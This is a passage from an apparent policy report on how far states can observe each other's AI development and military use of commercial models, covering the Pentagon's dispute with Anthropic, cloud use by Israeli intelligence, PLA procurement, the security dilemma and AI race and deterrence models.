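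Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, including data, compute and risks. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the questions and the set of companies also changed. The decline makes verification harder for a rival state, because analysts now have to estimate the compute behind most leading American models from indirect evidence.

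### A secret national project, or shared figures?

Some people in Washington want the government to go much further than classification. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how such a project might work without taking a position on whether it should happen. One argument for the project is security, and the paper cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help.

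A government project would not necessarily be safe from spies. Gladstone's researchers warned that using existing data centres could doom the project from the start, because some might be impossible to make secure enough. In that case, the government would need to build new ones, which satellites could see. It could hide what its researchers were doing, but probably not that the project existed.

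The original Manhattan Project also had difficulty keeping its work secret. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb while he was working on it. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had already noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If American AI researchers all stopped publishing at once, analysts in Beijing would probably draw a similar conclusion.

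A secret project would also escape much of the scrutiny that companies now face from customers, journalists and outside testers. Hastings-Woodhouse would replace some of that scrutiny with an expert board that Congress empowers to block new training runs, internal auditors, and a protected way for staff to report dangers. These checks would all still be inside the project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to nuclear analogies and argues that they misdirect AI policy.

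The Trump administration's best-known AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is not secret. Trump launched it in November 2025, and it joins the Energy Department's laboratories with companies and universities. Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have committed over $2.4 billion to it. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. An intelligence chief is likely to keep more secrets than the Energy Department does, but the announcement does not amount to a national project to build AGI.

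IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that companies publish more about how far AI has taken over AI research, while the government helps them protect their model weights. Anthropic has already published some such results. In one safety research project, its models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. A Chinese developer who reads this learns that the models are useful for research, but not how to build them.

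Figures for total training compute, the share of chips a company uses for research, and the time between finishing a model and releasing it would help a foreign government judge how fast the company is moving. They would do little to help a competitor catch up, because a competitor needs the weights, data, chips and methods. Rivals can already estimate some of these figures, though not precisely.

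One good objection to disclosure is that knowing something works can save a competitor years of doubt. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed that the model did better the longer it worked on a problem, but didn't publish the training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of similar ability. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, and customers would have noticed what o1 could do even if OpenAI had published no figures. The objection is stronger for unreleased models, where a published score might be a rival's first evidence that a new approach works. A company could reduce this risk by immediately publishing its compute and the share of its research that is automated, but withholding scores that point to a new method until the model is on sale.

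## How do armed forces use commercial AI, and how much of it can be seen?

A company's compute and release dates, even if published, would not show a rival state whether soldiers were using its models. Armed forces in the United States, China and Israel have used commercial AI or commercial cloud services. Outsiders know this from contracts, tenders, court papers and leaks, which usually identify the customer and sometimes the product. These sources rarely show what the customer did with the product, and often the developer doesn't know either.

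### Four routes from civilian AI to military use

The simplest way for armed forces to obtain commercial AI is through a contract between a defence ministry and an AI developer. The developer either gives the ministry access to its online service or supplies a copy of the model for the ministry's own network.

An armed force can also rent storage and computing power from a cloud company, as a bank or retailer would. It may run its own software there or use the AI tools the company sells, such as transcription and translation.

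A civilian company or university can supply an armed force by selling it a finished product or doing research for it. The supplier may build the product on another developer's model, and that developer may never learn of the deal.

An armed force can also download an open-weight model, train it further on military material and run it on its own computers. It doesn't need anyone's help or agreement to do this.

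| Route | What outsiders may learn | What they rarely learn | What the developer or provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a developer | The parties and the maximum value | The tasks and the number of users | Requests to its own online service, but almost nothing on a classified network |
| Rented cloud | That a contract exists | What data the customer stores, and why | How much the customer uses and pays, but usually not the content |
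| Civilian supplier | The tender, the winner and a short description | Whether the product works, and which model is inside it | The supplier knows its customer, but the model's developer may not |
| Open-weight model | The model itself, and sometimes a paper or tender that mentions it | Who runs it, where and how often | Nothing after the download |

The routes by which armed forces get commercial AI often overlap. The Pentagon has used Anthropic's Claude through platforms run by Anthropic's partners, so a developer, cloud companies and a defence contractor were all involved.

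### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling at about the same time. The ceiling limits spending but does not show how much the Pentagon has used the models. The announcements described the work only in general terms.

Much more became public after Anthropic sued the government in March 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists facts that neither side disputes, including that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025.

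Anthropic limits the ordinary commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions, running software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and making customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the detection software only gives each prompt a risk score and can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it.

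The court describes Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit". By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not have detected a violation of either prohibition from its own systems. It knew who its customer was, but otherwise it could see about as little as if the customer had downloaded the model.

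### The dispute over limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

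On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Within a week Hegseth had formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

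The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). In August Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the other. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September the Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, as the Associated Press reported in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

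Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic could not reach a model after delivery. The judges in Washington focused on what Anthropic does before delivery, noting that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both descriptions can be right, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will also refuse them on a sealed network where its developer sees nothing. A developer can therefore limit some uses of a model without being able to observe any of them.

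The ruling in Washington lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to it.

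### What is known about Claude's use in war

Several news reports describe military use of Claude. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used it in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a March Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Anthropic could not have confirmed either report from its own logs, because it cannot see the prompts.

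Developers may hear about military use less formally. The Pentagon complained in court that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The record does not show what worried the executive, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

It is also hard to tell how much the Pentagon still uses Claude. A Pentagon memorandum of 5 March told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 1 September. The Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to a report on 10 September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

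On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader set of restrictions than the two the California court listed. Outsiders can compare these statements with one another but cannot check them against the Pentagon's records.

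### Company policies on military use

Anthropic kept its two restrictions while other developers were relaxing theirs. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In November 2024 Meta exempted American government agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its Llama models. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

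Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. In July 2026 OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two are close to the restrictions that led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He runs a competitor, and outsiders cannot judge his criticism without seeing the full contracts.

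These policies would do little to reassure China. The surveillance limits protect people in the United States, and Anthropic's terms explicitly allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Even if a Chinese official believed the Pentagon had followed every rule, they could still conclude that it was using Claude against China.

### Microsoft's cloud and Israeli intelligence

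In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The journalists had seen leaked Microsoft documents and interviewed people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to the Guardian, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the intelligence sources said the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes.

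A satellite could not have found any of this, because a Dutch data centre that stores phone calls for an intelligence agency looks the same as one that stores a retailer's records. Microsoft hadn't found it either when it announced in May 2025 that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

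After the Guardian's report, the Israeli military said that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft ordered a second review. In September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then cut off the ministry's access to some services.

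Smith said Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content. The reviewers used Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. Those records could confirm that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI tools, but the claim that the data included millions of phone calls came from the leaks. Microsoft could probably have checked its records much earlier, and seems to have looked closely only after journalists told it what to look for.

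The exposure also made Unit 8200 harder to monitor. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An agency that expects its cloud provider to investigate can also keep its data on its own servers, where the provider has no billing records to check.

### Military-civil fusion in China

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Beijing wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies to work more closely with the civilian sector, according to *Executive Summary from "Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion"* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Daily Excelsior's *China's deepening civilian,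 military AI ties pose challenge to US* links the policy to the official targets of a modernised PLA by 2035 and a "world-class" military by 2049.

The Chinese government uses subsidies, tax incentives and other benefits to get civilian technology companies to adapt their products for the PLA, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A company may therefore sell to the PLA simply because it pays well. The policy does not show that every Chinese AI company works for the PLA, and in 2021 the analysts Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials often overstated how well it worked. The American armed forces also try to draw on universities and private companies, according to a newspaper article reprinted by Magzter.

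For CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 PLA notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. The notices named 1,560 winners, 338 of which they studied in detail. They divided these 338 into state-owned defence companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are firms that do not report any state ownership.

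Close to three-quarters of the 338 contract winners were nontraditional vendors, and two-thirds of those had started after 2010. CSET found that these vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but an average of only about three each. Many of the largest suppliers were still the organisations that have long developed technology for the PLA. The three-quarters figure may not apply to the other 1,222 winners, and some firms may have state investors they do not report.

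Universities and research institutes can be major military suppliers while also working with researchers abroad. Datenna, a Dutch company that sells data on Chinese organisations, found that Xi'an Jiaotong University had won 82 of 114 military bids and that an atmospheric research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had won 12 of 19. The institute made 18 cooperation agreements with Western institutions between 2014 and 2019. A foreign partner who checked the procurement records could have learned of its military work, but the figures do not show that any Western research reached the PLA. Datenna also has a commercial interest in making such links look important.

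### What tenders can prove

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of tenders, or purchase requests, from units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in 2023 and 2024. According to CSET, the units asked for software to combine data from different sensors, use public information to support strategic decisions, and help choose targets. The Decoder reports that they also asked for systems to predict social unrest and influence how adversaries see events. Many of the deadlines were short, which suggests that the PLA wanted to try many cheap products quickly.

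A procurement request shows that a unit wanted something, and an award notice shows that it chose a supplier, but neither shows that the supplier delivered a working product or that soldiers used it. Suppliers also have reason to call ordinary software "intelligent" when the army is paying for AI, so analysts who search for such words may count too many products. They may also miss AI that a unit bought as part of a vehicle or a radar.

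The most sensitive purchases are probably missing from public procurement records, because the PLA has no reason to advertise them. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, and noted that the PLA prefers to keep its real technical capabilities secret. These records are better evidence of what the PLA buys openly than of its most advanced AI.

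The records may also become harder to get. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Beijing had restricted foreigners' access to several Chinese databases, partly because American think tanks, including CSET, had used such sources in reports on China. Publishing findings from public records can therefore make later research harder.

### A military model built on Llama

In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper in which six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described adapting an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to build a military system called ChatBIT. The system was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions.

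The researchers further trained the model behind ChatBIT on about 100,000 military dialogues. They said ChatBIT did better than some models with roughly 90% of GPT-4's ability, but did not explain how they measured this. Reuters found no sign in the paper that the PLA had put ChatBIT into service.

Meta said that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its usage policy, but it could not enforce the policy once the researchers had the weights. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 26 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one H100. A researcher could run it in an office without Meta knowing, and satellite images would not show it.

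Outsiders learned of ChatBIT because its makers published a paper that named Meta's Llama as the model they had started from. If the paper had said only "an open-source language model", Meta could not have identified the model from its own records. No one can say how many unpublished military projects use Llama.

### DeepSeek and the PLA

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organisations, and had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify the procurement figures, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

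A Reuters investigation published in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model. It also reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Earlier that year, the South China Morning Post reported that PLA hospitals were using DeepSeek's models to help doctors plan treatment. Counting mentions of DeepSeek would not distinguish medical uses like these from its use in a military vehicle.

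The tenders are good evidence that PLA units want to use DeepSeek's models, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek helps them, because anyone can download the weights. A contractor could install a model on an army server and put DeepSeek's name in the paperwork without telling the company. Proving willing support would require other evidence, such as a contract signed by DeepSeek, payments to it, or the presence of its engineers at a military institute. The official's claim about technology services is more relevant than the 150 mentions, but the official published no evidence for it.

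DeepSeek's licences do not settle the question either. The original licence for V3, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the standard MIT software licence, which allows use for any purpose. A PLA unit can therefore run R1 without breaking DeepSeek's terms and without DeepSeek knowing.

Running the models takes little equipment. V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to hold them and together draw about 20 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten found that even a site using five times that much power would not look distinctive from outside.

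A dispute about Alibaba is different because it concerns services that the company would have to provide itself. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused Alibaba of supporting Chinese military operations against American targets and giving the PLA access to customer data. Alibaba and the Chinese government denied the accusations. If Alibaba did provide these services, it probably has some record of them, as Microsoft did of the Israeli ministry's use of its cloud. The American government has not published the intelligence behind the memo, and no outsider has inspected Alibaba's records.

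### Does commercial openness conceal military use?

A government may suspect that its rival's commercial AI companies are a cover for military work. Cover means deliberately misleading outsiders about the purpose of a place or product, as the Soviet Union did when it developed biological weapons at supposedly civilian institutes. Ordinary confidentiality can also hide military work, without any deception. Cloud companies protect the privacy of all their customers, and armies classify their operations whether or not they bought the software from a civilian company.

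Most of the public cases involve ordinary confidentiality. The Pentagon announced its agreements with AI developers, the PLA advertised its tenders, and ChatBIT's makers published a paper. The Israeli military came closer to deliberate cover because it denied working with Microsoft on storing or processing data, but Azure is a genuine commercial service with many other customers.

American officials have also accused DeepSeek of trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. That would be deliberate deception, but it would hide the buyer rather than the PLA's use of AI. None of these cases shows a state setting up an AI company as a front for its armed forces. However, the cases became public through announcements, publications and leaks, so they would not include a front that avoided all three.

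Whether a developer publishes its weights is a separate question. The table compares what a rival can test with what the developer can observe.

| How the developer supplies the model | Can a rival government test it? | Does the developer know who uses it? | Can the developer see the requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Yes, without the developer's help | No | No |
| The developer's own online service | Partly, if it can get an account | Often, but customers can use false identities | Usually |
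| A closed model on a classified network | No | Yes | No |

Outsiders can test a model whose weights are published, but they can't see who uses it. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so American officials have a good idea of what any PLA unit with enough chips could do with that model. They can't tell which units have downloaded it. A unit could also make the model better at a particular job by training it further on military data, and CAISI's test wouldn't show that improvement.

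A developer that runs its model as an online service has a chance to notice military or intelligence use. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The hackers had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translation, research and fixing code.

But a rival government gains little from the developer's knowledge unless the developer shares it. If DeepSeek kept its weights private and served the PLA from its own data centre, the United States would not see the PLA's requests and could no longer test the model on US servers. A rival learns even less from a closed model on a classified network, such as Claude Gov, than from published weights.

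Publishing a model's weights makes its use harder to see, mainly because there is no longer a central set of records. A developer that runs an online service has records of accounts and payments, and usually logs of requests. An employee could leak them, a spy could steal them, or the developer could agree to show them to an inspector. Once a model can be downloaded, only the organisations that run copies of it hold such records. An army that wants to keep its use secret can store them on a classified network or delete them.

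## How does uncertainty about hidden AI work turn into suspicion between states?

A government can't tell from outside whether a rival's army is secretly using a downloaded model, so it has to guess. It has reason to assume the worst, because overlooking a real military programme could do it far more harm than preparing for an imaginary one. Its preparations then give the rival reason to worry.

### The security dilemma

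In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave the best-known account of this problem. The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, even if it wants only to keep what it has. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built a fleet, British leaders concluded that it could only be a weapon against Britain. Jervis thinks they were right about the German fleet but overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany.

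The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether an observer can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense. Jervis combines these two questions into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel secure |
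| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning signs | Doubly stable |

Governments look for things that a peaceful state would have no reason to want. Jervis notes that new transport links alarm a neighbour more when they have no commercial value. A data centre seldom offers such a clue, because a country might build one for better chatbots or to prepare for cyberwar. Frontier AI therefore belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where states can't tell offensive from defensive preparations. The column depends on how much advantage a lead gives. If the first state to build vastly superhuman AI could disarm everyone else, AI is in the "doubly dangerous" box. If rivals catch up within months and can use similar models to repair their own software, the box to its right fits better.

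A government makes the dilemma worse when it knows its own intentions are peaceful and assumes its rival knows this too, because it may then take any objection as a sign of guilt. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any peaceful country had cause to fear NATO. Acheson replied with the proverb "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis also describes the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s were so anxious to avoid provoking a Germany that might only be insecure that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

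### When does it pay to hedge?

Some invented numbers show how a mild suspicion can grow. Suppose a hidden rival programme would cost an unprepared state 100, and full insurance against it costs 10. The insurance might be a secret AI programme of the state's own. If *p* is the chance that the rival programme exists, insurance pays on average when

*p* × 100 > 10,

that is, whenever the state thinks the chance is above 10%. It will therefore often insure itself against a programme that it believes probably does not exist.

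Now take two states, neither of which has a hidden programme. State A thinks there is a 12% chance that B has one, while B puts the chance for A at 6%. A hedges by building a guarded data centre on a military base. B reckons that a state with a hidden programme would build such a site 90% of the time, and a state without one 40% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability after new evidence, gives B a new estimate of

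0.06 × 0.9 ÷ (0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.4) ≈ 12.6%.

This is above 10%, so B builds a guarded site too. A reasons the same way about B's site and raises its estimate from 12% to 23%. Each state has now spent 10 on insurance against a threat that does not exist, and is more suspicious than before.

The outcome depends on the kind of hedge. If A had spent the 10 on repairing flaws in its own software, B would have learned nothing alarming, because states with and without hidden programmes would be about equally likely to do that.

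Jervis thinks inspections can ease the dilemma when each side is willing to cooperate if the other does. Inspections have to be more thorough once suspicion has grown. At the start, A would have stopped hedging after a clean inspection that had at least a 19% chance of catching a hidden programme. After B builds its guarded site, the inspection needs at least a 64% chance of catching one before A will stop hedging.

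The stakes matter even more. If the harm to A from a hidden programme were 1,000 instead of 100, A would hedge at a suspicion of 1%. An inspection would have to catch 93% of hidden programmes to bring A's original suspicion of 12% below that level. Jervis quotes a similar argument from the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a crash programme said that if the Russians got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". Opponents thought the United States was far enough ahead to wait and see.

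### The Soviet Union and Iraq

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Much of the work took place at the institutes of Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and other civilian products. The disguise worked partly because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for weapons or for civilian products. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections.

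In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. US intelligence suspected the laboratory, but Western agencies greatly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

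American agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

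Some of the evidence had involved dual-use goods. Iraq had ordered high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought they were more likely to be for ordinary artillery rockets, and they were right. Other evidence came from an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ laboratories. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to think he might still have some.

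Either kind of error, missing a hidden programme or suspecting one that does not exist, can lead to the other. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than Western agencies had believed. Analysts did not want to be fooled again, and in 2002 they mistook gaps in the evidence for signs of concealment. An agency that has just missed a breakthrough by a Chinese or American AI developer could react in the same way.

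Hedging is much more dangerous when a state does it by attacking. A false alarm leads to a loss of only 10 in the hedging example, but in Iraq it contributed to a war.

### Can it be dangerous to know a rival's progress?

Even if ignorance causes suspicion, more information may not help. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, raises this doubt with a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI.

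The simplest version has two teams. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, also between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to both teams. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is enmity. For total enemies, *e* is 1, so losing is as bad as a disaster.

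If the teams know each other's skill, the leader can work out how much safety it can keep without being overtaken. Call its lead *d*, its safety level *s*, and the enmity between the teams *e*, where 1 means total enemies. The trailing team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. It prefers to overtake when *s* is above *d* ÷ *e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at *d* ÷ *e*, or at the maximum of 1 if its lead is larger than *e*. Between total enemies, a leader with a lead of 0.2 sets its safety at 0.2 and accepts an 80% risk of disaster.

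The next table gives the average risk of disaster for three versions of the two-team race. In the last row, skill varies between 0 and 2, so skill matters more than cutting corners.

| Skill range | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0–1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0–2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger rises as teams learn more about themselves and each other. The table supports this conclusion for self-knowledge, since every race is safest when the teams know nothing. But a real government has a fair idea of how its own country's developers are doing, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. In those columns, learning about the rival makes no difference in the first race, reduces the risk in the second and increases it in the third.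 The model is therefore a weak argument against transparency between states, though it shows that transparency can increase the risk.

Later work suggests that the kind of information matters. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high enough risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals did. If they can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give up first. Evidence that a rival has stopped would be valuable to both.

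In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), states race more readily when they are sure that someone can build superintelligence, so evidence that it is within reach may do harm. Moderate doubt makes a joint pause attractive in more cases, because neither side is certain that the race can be won. In the model, a pause is also easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

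News that a rival is ahead may also be dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a race in which unsafe choices sped up their progress but raised their risk. Players took more unsafe options when they fell behind or when their opponent had just taken one, and fewer when they were ahead. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the planned comparison. The players were also individuals in a laboratory game, so the result only hints at how governments behave.

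Together these studies favour selective disclosure. For example, two states could show each other that a large training run had stopped without revealing which had the better model. Racing makes even this harder because it is likely to promote secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect suspicious states to go beyond hedging. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if the project threatens to give the rival unchecked power. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

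The threatened attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks has said that one possible trigger is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most likely route to superintelligence.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state that suffers an attack can still destroy the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that an AI race offers no such second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field. A state that wants to stop its rival therefore has to act before the rival succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied attacks on Nazi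 Germany's. The German case shows that saboteurs can overrate a threat. When Norwegian commandos wrecked a heavy-water plant in 1943, Germany had already given up on building a bomb during the war, but the Allies did not know this.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them. A threat of attack deters a rival from a dangerous project only if giving up the project makes an attack less likely. If a state's intelligence is so poor that it would attack 60% of dangerous projects and 40% of harmless ones, its rival reduces the risk of attack by only 20 percentage points by holding back. That may not be enough to justify giving up a chance at superintelligence.

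### Objections and replies

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China can't see each other's progress well enough for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to work. Chips and data centres can be a poor guide to capability, and he gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. Washington, for example, might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack it. It might also miss a real superintelligence project.

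Arnold also thinks the threat of sabotage would make observation harder. A state that fears an attack has a reason to understate its progress and tighten security. Spying on a rival's progress can increase tension, because the rival can't tell whether the spies want to monitor its research or steal it. If each side thinks the other is about to attack, either may attack first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this plan is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. MIRI also doubts that there is a clear point at which to attack, because AI systems take over research gradually and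 a developer can keep each step small.

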